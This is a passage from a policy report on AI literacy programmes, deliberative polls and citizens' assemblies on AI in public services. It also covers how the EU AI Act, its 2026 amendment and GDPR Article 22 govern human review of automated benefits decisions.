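On 19 November 2026 EU ministers approved conclusions on AI skills. The aim, according to the Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026), is to equip citizens at every stage of life to engage with AI critically and responsibly. According to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work* (2026), the ministers urged governments to adapt education at all levels, support teachers, retrain workers and safeguard human agency, and asked the European Commission to work on literacy frameworks for people beyond school age. Council conclusions are not binding, so their influence depends on what the 27 governments do next, and they are too recent to have had any effect.

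EU ministers approved conclusions on young people and disinformation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges action to shield young people from growing online disinformation risks* (2026). The conclusions call for young people to have a stronger voice in democratic decisions, but only those about the information environment. The Commission also plans to pilot an AI Literacy Certificate from the 2027/28 school year, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* reports.

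European schools can use the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) to decide what to teach about AI. This framework for primary and secondary schools sets out 19 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Over 2,000 people from more than 100 countries commented on the draft (Rowe, 2026). The framework is an optional reference for teachers and curriculum designers, so nobody can yet say how many pupils it will reach.

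Some of its exercises resemble problems that a benefits office faces. In one, pupils list the kinds of data that someone could collect about a person, then use what they know of each other to identify what the data leave out. In another, a teacher calls out everyday tasks and pupils walk to corners of the room labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". They defend their choices and change corners if someone convinces them. A teacher could easily add "stopping a family's benefits" to the tasks.

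But none of the 19 competences is about contesting a decision that somebody has made about you. Rowe stresses that pupils should learn when not to use AI, but a claimant can't opt out of DWP's model. Teachers could help fill this gap by giving older pupils a refusal letter and the facts of the case, then asking them to find the error and write the challenge. They could check whether pupils identified the factual error, cited evidence and sent the letter to the right place in time. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it would cost very little.

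UNESCO published two frameworks of its own in 2024, one for students with 12 competencies and one for teachers with 15. Each student competency belongs to one of four areas (a human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and applications, and system design) and one of three levels. The first area progresses from human agency to human accountability to citizenship, so the framework is closer to the third civic aim than most such documents. Both frameworks are guidance for education ministries. By UNESCO's count, only 15 countries had AI learning objectives in their national curricula in 2022.

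Frameworks like these list what pupils should be able to do, but don't show that lessons teach them to do it. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will assess media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). The results should show how well pupils in different countries perform, but not whether their performance is due to their lessons.

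The French workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* provides better evidence because the researchers watched what pupils did. They had 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 solve six science problems with a chatbot, and 76 of the pupils had attended the two-hour workshop two days earlier. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils weren't told that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

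| | Attended the workshop | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted good prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted poor prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The difference for good prompts could easily be due to chance. Workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, so unlike the Estonian students who read about ChatGPT, they seem to have become more discerning and not just more suspicious. However, the school allocated whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts longer than two days, or that pupils who question a chatbot's science answers would later question a letter from the tax office.

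### Courses for adults and students

Finland's Elements of AI is probably the best-known public course. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched it in 2018 to teach the basics to 1 per cent of Finns, about 55,000 people. It is free and online, and requires no programming. Its chapters cover what AI is, how programs search for solutions, probability, machine learning, neural networks and social implications. The probability chapter teaches Bayes' rule, which the fraud calculation above requires. Finland later paid for translations into the EU's official languages, and more than a million people have signed up. However, no controlled study seems to have tested whether people who finish the course judge a machine's advice any better.

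Universities have begun to offer AI courses open to students of any subject. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Xu, Procko and colleagues, 2025) describes one at the University of Texas at Austin that 206 students completed. Students train an image classifier without writing code and learn how a model can look accurate while failing on rare cases. For example, if 3 per cent of claims were fraudulent, a program that called every claim honest would be right 97 per cent of the time but would detect no fraud. Students finish by writing a report on the ethics of an AI tool of their choice. The published results are ratings of the course, which were high.

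*From Understanding to Creation* (Shehu, 2026) describes a more technical course at George Mason University in Virginia, for up to 40 students a term. Students test whether a chatbot's fluent explanations reflect valid reasoning, debate each other twice, and build an AI tool that they defend before outside evaluators. Shehu found that students' work moved from intuition to technically grounded designs with safeguards. This comes closer to measuring judgement than a satisfaction score does, but Shehu both taught the course and coded the students' work for the analysis, and there was no comparison group.

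Shehu also describes a New York University course for librarians and other professional staff, who learn in small groups with trained facilitators. Participants' ratings of their own understanding rose from about 4 to 6 out of 10. Librarians are a good audience because people often ask them for help with official letters they can't understand.

Hardly any of these courses measure whether students become better at taking part in public decisions. In *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts*, Yacoby (2026) surveyed students about a course at Wellesley College, and all 12 who answered felt better prepared to join public conversations about AI. However, the course requires some calculus and programming, and students' own sense of being prepared is weak evidence that they are.

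### How a random group of citizens deliberates

Few people will take a university course before their government decides whether to automate something. Another approach is to teach a small, randomly chosen group about one decision and ask what they think.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the steps. Organisers survey the opinions of a random sample of the population. Participants then receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Finally, they retake the survey. Random selection prevents campaigners from making up most of the group, and a moderator stops the most talkative members from dominating the discussion.

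Like a deliberative poll, a citizens' assembly starts with random selection, evidence and facilitated discussion, but it usually lasts longer and its members write recommendations together. A poll shows how opinions changed on questions the organisers chose, whereas an assembly can choose its own questions, which makes its results harder to compare.

### Norway: 207 people and three decisions

In June and September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, researchers ran a deliberative poll on AI in Norwegian public services (Arnesen, Broderstad, Fishkin and colleagues, 2024, *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*). They asked participants about using AI to decide where refugees should settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and whom to release on parole.

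Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI* describes a five-hour online event in which an automated moderator guided the discussions. Each group chose questions for the experts by majority vote. The researchers invited a random sample of 24,001 people, of whom 207 took part. Of these, 118 discussed AI and 89 discussed carbon capture and storage as a control group. The article's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), reports the participants' average support for AI on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly).

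| Decision | Discussed AI: before → after | Discussed carbon capture: before → after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | +0.97 |

On parole, the average view moved from slightly opposed to slightly in favour. Arnesen and colleagues connect the increases with greater knowledge, but they measured knowledge by asking people how much they knew. On a five-point scale, those who discussed AI rated their knowledge of it about 0.4 points higher afterwards, while the control group's rating hardly changed.

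Support for AI also rose by surprisingly similar amounts across uses. Before the event, people supported AI for settling refugees 0.70 points more than for parole, and afterwards 0.74 points more. If deliberation had taught them which decisions suit a machine, one might have expected this gap to change more. This doesn't show that they judged badly, because there is no right answer to score them against. But it resembles the effect of the training courses that made people more suspicious of every recommendation, except that here people became more favourable to AI.

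Those who came were similar to those who didn't in sex, income and country of birth, but 61 per cent of them had higher education, compared with 37 per cent of everyone invited. The researchers reweighted the results by age, sex and county and got essentially the same answers, but this didn't correct for the difference in education.

The poll was a research project, and Arnesen's policy brief doesn't mention any authority making a decision because of it. Norway wasn't yet using AI for decisions that directly affected individuals. The brief recommends that authorities hold such events in future.

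### Switzerland: 40 people and 20 proposals

Organisers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, sent letters to 7,000 randomly chosen people to recruit members for a November 2025 assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 answered a survey and 177 of those were willing to give up four days. The organisers then chose 40 members by weighted lottery. University graduates were overrepresented among the volunteers, at 49 per cent, but the weighting reduced their share to 38 per cent of the assembly.

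Members spent the first day learning about AI and talking to two members of parliament. On the second day they questioned experts and grouped their concerns into eight clusters. On the third day they narrowed these to five issues. On the fourth they wrote proposals, voted where they disagreed and edited the text together on a large screen. The 20 proposals include a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for work made by humans, and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

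Members also agreed on a general principle, "AI, good servant, bad master". They didn't want AI to make decisions in their place and called for limits on its autonomy. But none of their proposals names a public decision that should stay with people, or gives anyone a way to challenge an automated one. The assembly's subject was very broad, and unfair decisions by AI were the least common of six worries in the earlier survey, at 50 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for malicious uses such as hacking. The Norwegian poll did ask about AI in parole decisions, but participants could only say how much they supported it. They couldn't make their support conditional on, say, a hearing. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) criticises deliberative polls in general because participants can only choose among options that somebody else has defined.

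In the exit survey, members reported a more favourable view of AI than before, as in Norway, though there was no control group. Members rated the organisers' neutrality very highly, giving EPFL 9.8 out of 11. However, a professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction to AI, and one proposal was for lasting research funding, with EPFL named as an example. This doesn't show that anyone steered the members, but it would be safer for an organisation without a stake in AI research to choose the speakers.

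That matters more because officials and citizens start from different positions. In fAIrgov's surveys of over 9,000 Norwegians, public administrators were the most optimistic about AI in public services and ordinary citizens the most sceptical. If deliberation regularly moves citizens towards the officials' view, the citizens may have learned something, or people who favour AI may have written the briefing. Researchers could find out by giving some groups a briefing written by critics, such as people an automated system had wrongly accused.

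The Swiss authorities did not commit to acting on the proposals. The organisers plan to publicise them and explore how people could use them in future debates.

### Who should have to catch the error

One objection to AI literacy is that it makes individuals responsible for problems that institutions caused, as Robodebt already did. Better-educated recipients might have defended themselves more successfully, but over 400,000 people would each have had to do so. The people with the most to lose also tend to have the least time, money and confidence for an appeal. If a claimant failed to spot a department's mistake, the department could even point to free courses, making the claimant something like a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure.

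This is a good argument against offering literacy instead of better systems, but a weaker one against teaching people to contest decisions, because institutions often learn about their errors only when someone complains. Terry Carney could rule against Robodebt only because some recipients had appealed, but his rulings helped nobody else. An office that loses an appeal should therefore have to look for everyone in the same position and correct their cases without waiting for them to appeal. Under such a rule, the 400,000 people affected by Robodebt would not each have had to find the same error.

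### Few people and little power

Assemblies and polls involve very few people. If *n* randomly chosen people answer a question and a share *p* of them agree, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With opinion evenly split, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points for 40 people and 9 for 118. The formula is also valid only if everyone invited turns up, but over 99 per cent of those invited in Norway and Switzerland did not. Inviting more people would shrink the margin but wouldn't remove the bias from refusals. Paying participants would probably help, since fAIrgov found that higher payments made people more willing to come.

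A small random group may also miss the people whom automation has harmed. If one adult in 200 has had a benefit wrongly stopped, the chance that a group of 40 includes none of them is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82 per cent. Organisers can call such people as witnesses or reserve places for them.

One defence of small assemblies is that they aren't meant to be accurate surveys. Twelve jurors don't represent a country statistically either, but people accept their verdicts because they have heard the evidence. This defence works better for an assembly's reasons, which anyone can read and criticise, than for a poll's percentages. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* points out that a deliberative poll reports what a better-informed public would think, which may differ from what the actual public thinks. A minister who followed the Norwegian result could introduce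 AI into parole decisions against the wishes of most voters, who hadn't heard the evidence.

Technology could make deliberation cheaper. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* notes that moderated discussion seems to reduce polarisation, although the evidence comes from meetings in person. Norway's automated moderator is a step towards holding many more discussions at once. Replacing the participants with AI looks harder. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested AI agents built from the survey records of people who had taken part in a South Korean deliberative poll. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

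The same Korean poll is good evidence against the complaint that such groups have no power. In 2017 the government paused construction of two nuclear reactors and promised to respect the verdict of a citizens' panel. After studying the evidence and meeting for three days, 59.5 per cent of the panel's 471 members favoured finishing the reactors, and the government resumed construction although the president had campaigned against them. In Ireland, the referendums that legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018 both followed recommendations from bodies made up largely of randomly chosen citizens. An Irish parliamentary committee now wants a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

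President Emmanuel Macron promised France's climate convention that its proposals would go forward "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. It is much harder for a government to ignore part of the Korean panel's answer to a single question than to ignore some of the convention's 149 proposals.

A benefits department could copy the Korean approach by asking a citizens' panel, for example, whether it may suspend a payment on a computer match before the claimant can reply. HMRC made that decision without consulting the public when it suspended thousands of families' child benefit, and changed its practice only after the harm was done. A panel could have heard from fraud investigators, a parent who never boarded the flight in their travel record, and someone who knew how often such records were wrong. The department would have to promise beforehand either to follow the panel's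 answer or to explain publicly why it would not.

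## What the law asks of reviewers and their employers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates human review in more detail than most other laws. It divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A benefits agency that buys a model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both. The relevant articles set out what the provider and the reviewer's employer must give the reviewer, and they place no duties on the reviewer herself.

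Britain has left the EU, so suppose the caseworker's office is in an EU country. Most of the Act's rules on review apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including software that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. But the Act doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules people have written, so it probably wouldn't apply to a European copy of Robodebt.

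### Oversight by design

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
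- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 specifies the number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, so one reviewer is enough for a benefit claim. Two people must separately confirm each biometric match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for the police and border guards.

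DWP's practice of hiding the score would be hard to reconcile with this list, because staff can't interpret output they never see. A department in the EU could still hide the score from caseworkers, but it would have to assign oversight to someone else, such as the analysts who read the fairness statistics, and give them the power to stop the model.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. While the Act was being drafted, the European Parliament warned that people who rely on AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills, a concern close to Vallor's. Article 14 does not address this loss of practice, so an office could comply with it for 20 years and end up with no caseworker who had ever decided a claim unaided.

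### What the employer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency, as deployer, to choose reviewers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, and must suspend it and alert the authorities if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights. They must keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

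The man in the hostel would therefore learn that software had played a part in his refusal, but not that his address had counted against him. To find that out, he would need two other rights, which Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises. One is the right to obtain an explanation of an individual decision based on a listed high-risk system, and the other is the right to complain to the national authority that enforces the Act.

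Article 26's requirements for reviewers resemble Wagner's criteria for telling a decision from a rubber stamp, except that they don't mention time. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to read the file. But the article also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so the office might argue that it is free to allow 11 minutes a file.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must cover how, when and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them. It must also explain how human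 oversight will work and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the enforcing authority and update the assessment when circumstances change.

This is a weaker version of the written justification Ben Green wants, because the agency has to describe its oversight but doesn't have to test it or get it approved. An assessment could accurately state that a trained caseworker reviews every refusal without mentioning that she misses four out of five errors.

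### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing them. The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the duties were delayed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

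The high-risk rules apply to a system already in use on those dates only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The original Act set the same 2030 deadline, so the delay makes no difference to a benefits model that was already running in 2025. The delay helps agencies that start using a model between August 2026 and December 2027. Under the old timetable they would have had to comply at once, but they can now wait until 2030, which gives an agency with a weak system a reason to launch it before December 2027.

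The amendment also lets deployers reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment they may already have to carry out. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) stresses that the two assessments still have different purposes. A data protection assessment may thoroughly cover who can see a claimant's records but not what happens to her if the model is wrong.

The AI literacy duty has changed less than some summaries suggest. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, so effort was already part of the test. One online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, overstates the change by describing it as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need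 not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Because the word "sufficient" has gone, an authority that finds a poorly informed workforce has less to object to. It can still ask what the employer did, and the measures must still suit the staff, the setting and the people on whom the employer uses the system.

There was little chance to enforce the older wording. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reports that the duty applied from February 2025 but national authorities would start supervising it only on 3 August 2026, a week after the softer version took effect. The amendment probably matters less for a benefits caseworker than for someone who drafts emails with a chatbot, because Article 26 will still require the caseworker's employer to make sure she has the training to review a high-risk system.

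### When a score is the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that Article 22 applies to decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented, and there must be safeguards. Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data, so it could apply to a European scheme like Robodebt even if the AI Act did not.

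Organisations could try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on the machine's output. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score for her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept its detailed method secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

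The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that the court relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court feared a gap in protection if only the bank's final step counted, because the applicant would have no claim against SCHUFA and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it.

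It is unclear how far this ruling extends to a benefits office. The case involved three parties, and the gap the court feared is less likely when one agency both runs the model and decides the claim. Laux and Ruschemeier nevertheless read the judgment broadly. They argue that a decision can count as automated under Article 22 even if the provider and deployer have met every requirement of Articles 14 and 26, because that classification depends on how much the score determined the outcome.

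An office could measure that by hiding the recommendation in a random half of the cases where the software would refuse. Suppose caseworkers refuse 96 per cent of those claims when they see the recommendation and 70 per cent when they don't. The recommendation then accounts for about 26 refusals in every 100 such claims. No court has said how large that number must be before a caseworker is drawing "strongly" on the software, but the office would have a good defence if it were 2 and a very poor one if it were 60.

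The European Commission has proposed a separate bill that would loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban. Supporters want the law to make clear that a decision can be automated even if a person could have made it. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft from the member states' governments that appeared to drop the change. The bill was still going through the legislative process in July 2026.

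### American states

American rules on public agencies vary from state to state. A law New York passed in 2024 came closest to Article 26. It barred state agencies from using automated decisions to deliver public assistance without continuing review by people who understood the system's limits, were trained in it and could change the result. Amendments in 2025 narrowed the law considerably.

New Hampshire, also in 2024, required a responsible person to review an AI system's decision before it takes effect if the decision can't be reversed. This concentrates human effort where a mistake is permanent, but a benefits office could argue that any refusal is reversible on appeal, which does little to help a family that has no money for food this week. Texas in 2025 singled out systems that are meant to make important decisions themselves or to be a "controlling factor" in them. This is similar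 to the SCHUFA test, although the Texan definition depends on what the system is meant to do, while the European court looked at how banks actually used the score.

None of these state laws sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer should catch, and neither does the AI Act.

### The caseworker who accepts everything

Once the European rules apply, the caseworker's employer should be able to produce the following.

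| Rule | Who bears the duty | What the office should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider | Instructions that explain the model's limits and the risk of automation bias, and a working way to override or stop it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | Who reviews claims, what training and authority they have, the logs, and the notice to claimants |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | A rights assessment that predates the first use |
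| AI Act, Article 4 | Both | What it has done to develop staff's AI literacy |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever controls the data, usually the agency | That a person really decides, or that a law allows automation with safeguards |

Many organisations aren't ready for this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams asked for proof of oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

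Suppose the caseworker has attended the training, knows what automation bias is, and has an override button that she never presses. On a literal reading, the office meets Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 requires that she be able to reject an output but doesn't require her ever to do so, and her employer has given her the authority. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight. They argue that a provider or deployer that never checks whether its measures work makes this requirement meaningless, and that the occurrence of automation bias can be evidence of a breach.

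Proving it is difficult, because one wrong acceptance could be an ordinary mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and check time stamps for signs of inattention, though the system's own logs may not show how long the caseworker had each file open. A long record of her decisions would help. At 40 files a day, she decides about 5,000 claims in six months. If 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, she has seen 250 wrong ones, and a reviewer who caught even a fifth of them would have made about 50 corrections. If she made none, it would be practically impossible to explain that as bad luck. This calculation depends on rechecking a sample of files, which the Act doesn't explicitly require.

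Her position is weaker under the GDPR. If she adopts every recommendation without considering the claim, the software is in effect making the decisions, and the office needs a law that permits this. So her employer could have a full set of documents for the AI Act and still be making unlawful automated decisions.

### Too weak or too heavy?

Laux and Ruschemeier's main complaint is that the Act gives the explicit duty on automation bias only to providers. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but workload, fatigue and accountability, which deployers control, also cause the bias. They think the deployer's duty to train and support reviewers should cover automation bias too, although Article 26 doesn't mention it. Making reviewers aware of the bias is also a modest aim. Providers may conclude that a warning in the manual is enough, and the evidence on training suggests that knowing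 about a machine's weaknesses often doesn't stop people following its bad advice.

They also notice that the Act names automation bias but not the opposite error of distrusting a machine that is right. A provider worried about fines could design a system that encourages reviewers to object too often. If the software is accurate, these objections could easily add more mistakes than they remove.

Inspectors may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of men's. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 per cent and it fails the provider's test. But with so few candidates, an employer might reasonably call the result fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's number. *How to Test for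 Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also describes setting a clear standard for effective oversight as an unsolved problem.

The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they aren't meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review. Providers decide for themselves before launch whether a system qualifies, and Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision can still dominate it. This is a serious gap for some tools, but not for a fraud score, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

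Penalties may be weak in benefits cases. The maximum fine for breaking most of these duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but each country decides how far to fine its own public authorities. The Act applies this fine to breaches of Article 26 but not of Article 4 or Article 27, so national law determines the penalties for breaching those two.

In 2026 the legislators accepted the opposite complaint, that the duties are too heavy. The amending regulation's preamble states that compliance had cost more than expected and that strict literacy duties were a particular burden on smaller companies. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German AI course provider KI-Campus, welcomed the new wording as pragmatic because it kept the duty. The complaint seems fair with regard to literacy, because a small firm would have had to spend money on training to reach a "sufficient level" that nobody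 had defined, and the effect of such training on people's judgement is uncertain.

It is less convincing for reviewers in large agencies. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the best standard might be to test whether a particular arrangement produces automation bias, but they doubt that legislators will impose such a costly measure on every high-risk system. Some of the testing is fairly cheap, though. An office with 20 caseworkers who each decide 40 claims a day handles 4,000 a week. A blind recheck of a random 1 per cent would take one caseworker one day a week. If the software was wrong 5 per cent of the time, six months of checks would turn up about 50 wrong recommendations. That is too few to judge individual caseworkers, but enough to distinguish an office that catches half of the errors from one that catches a fifth.
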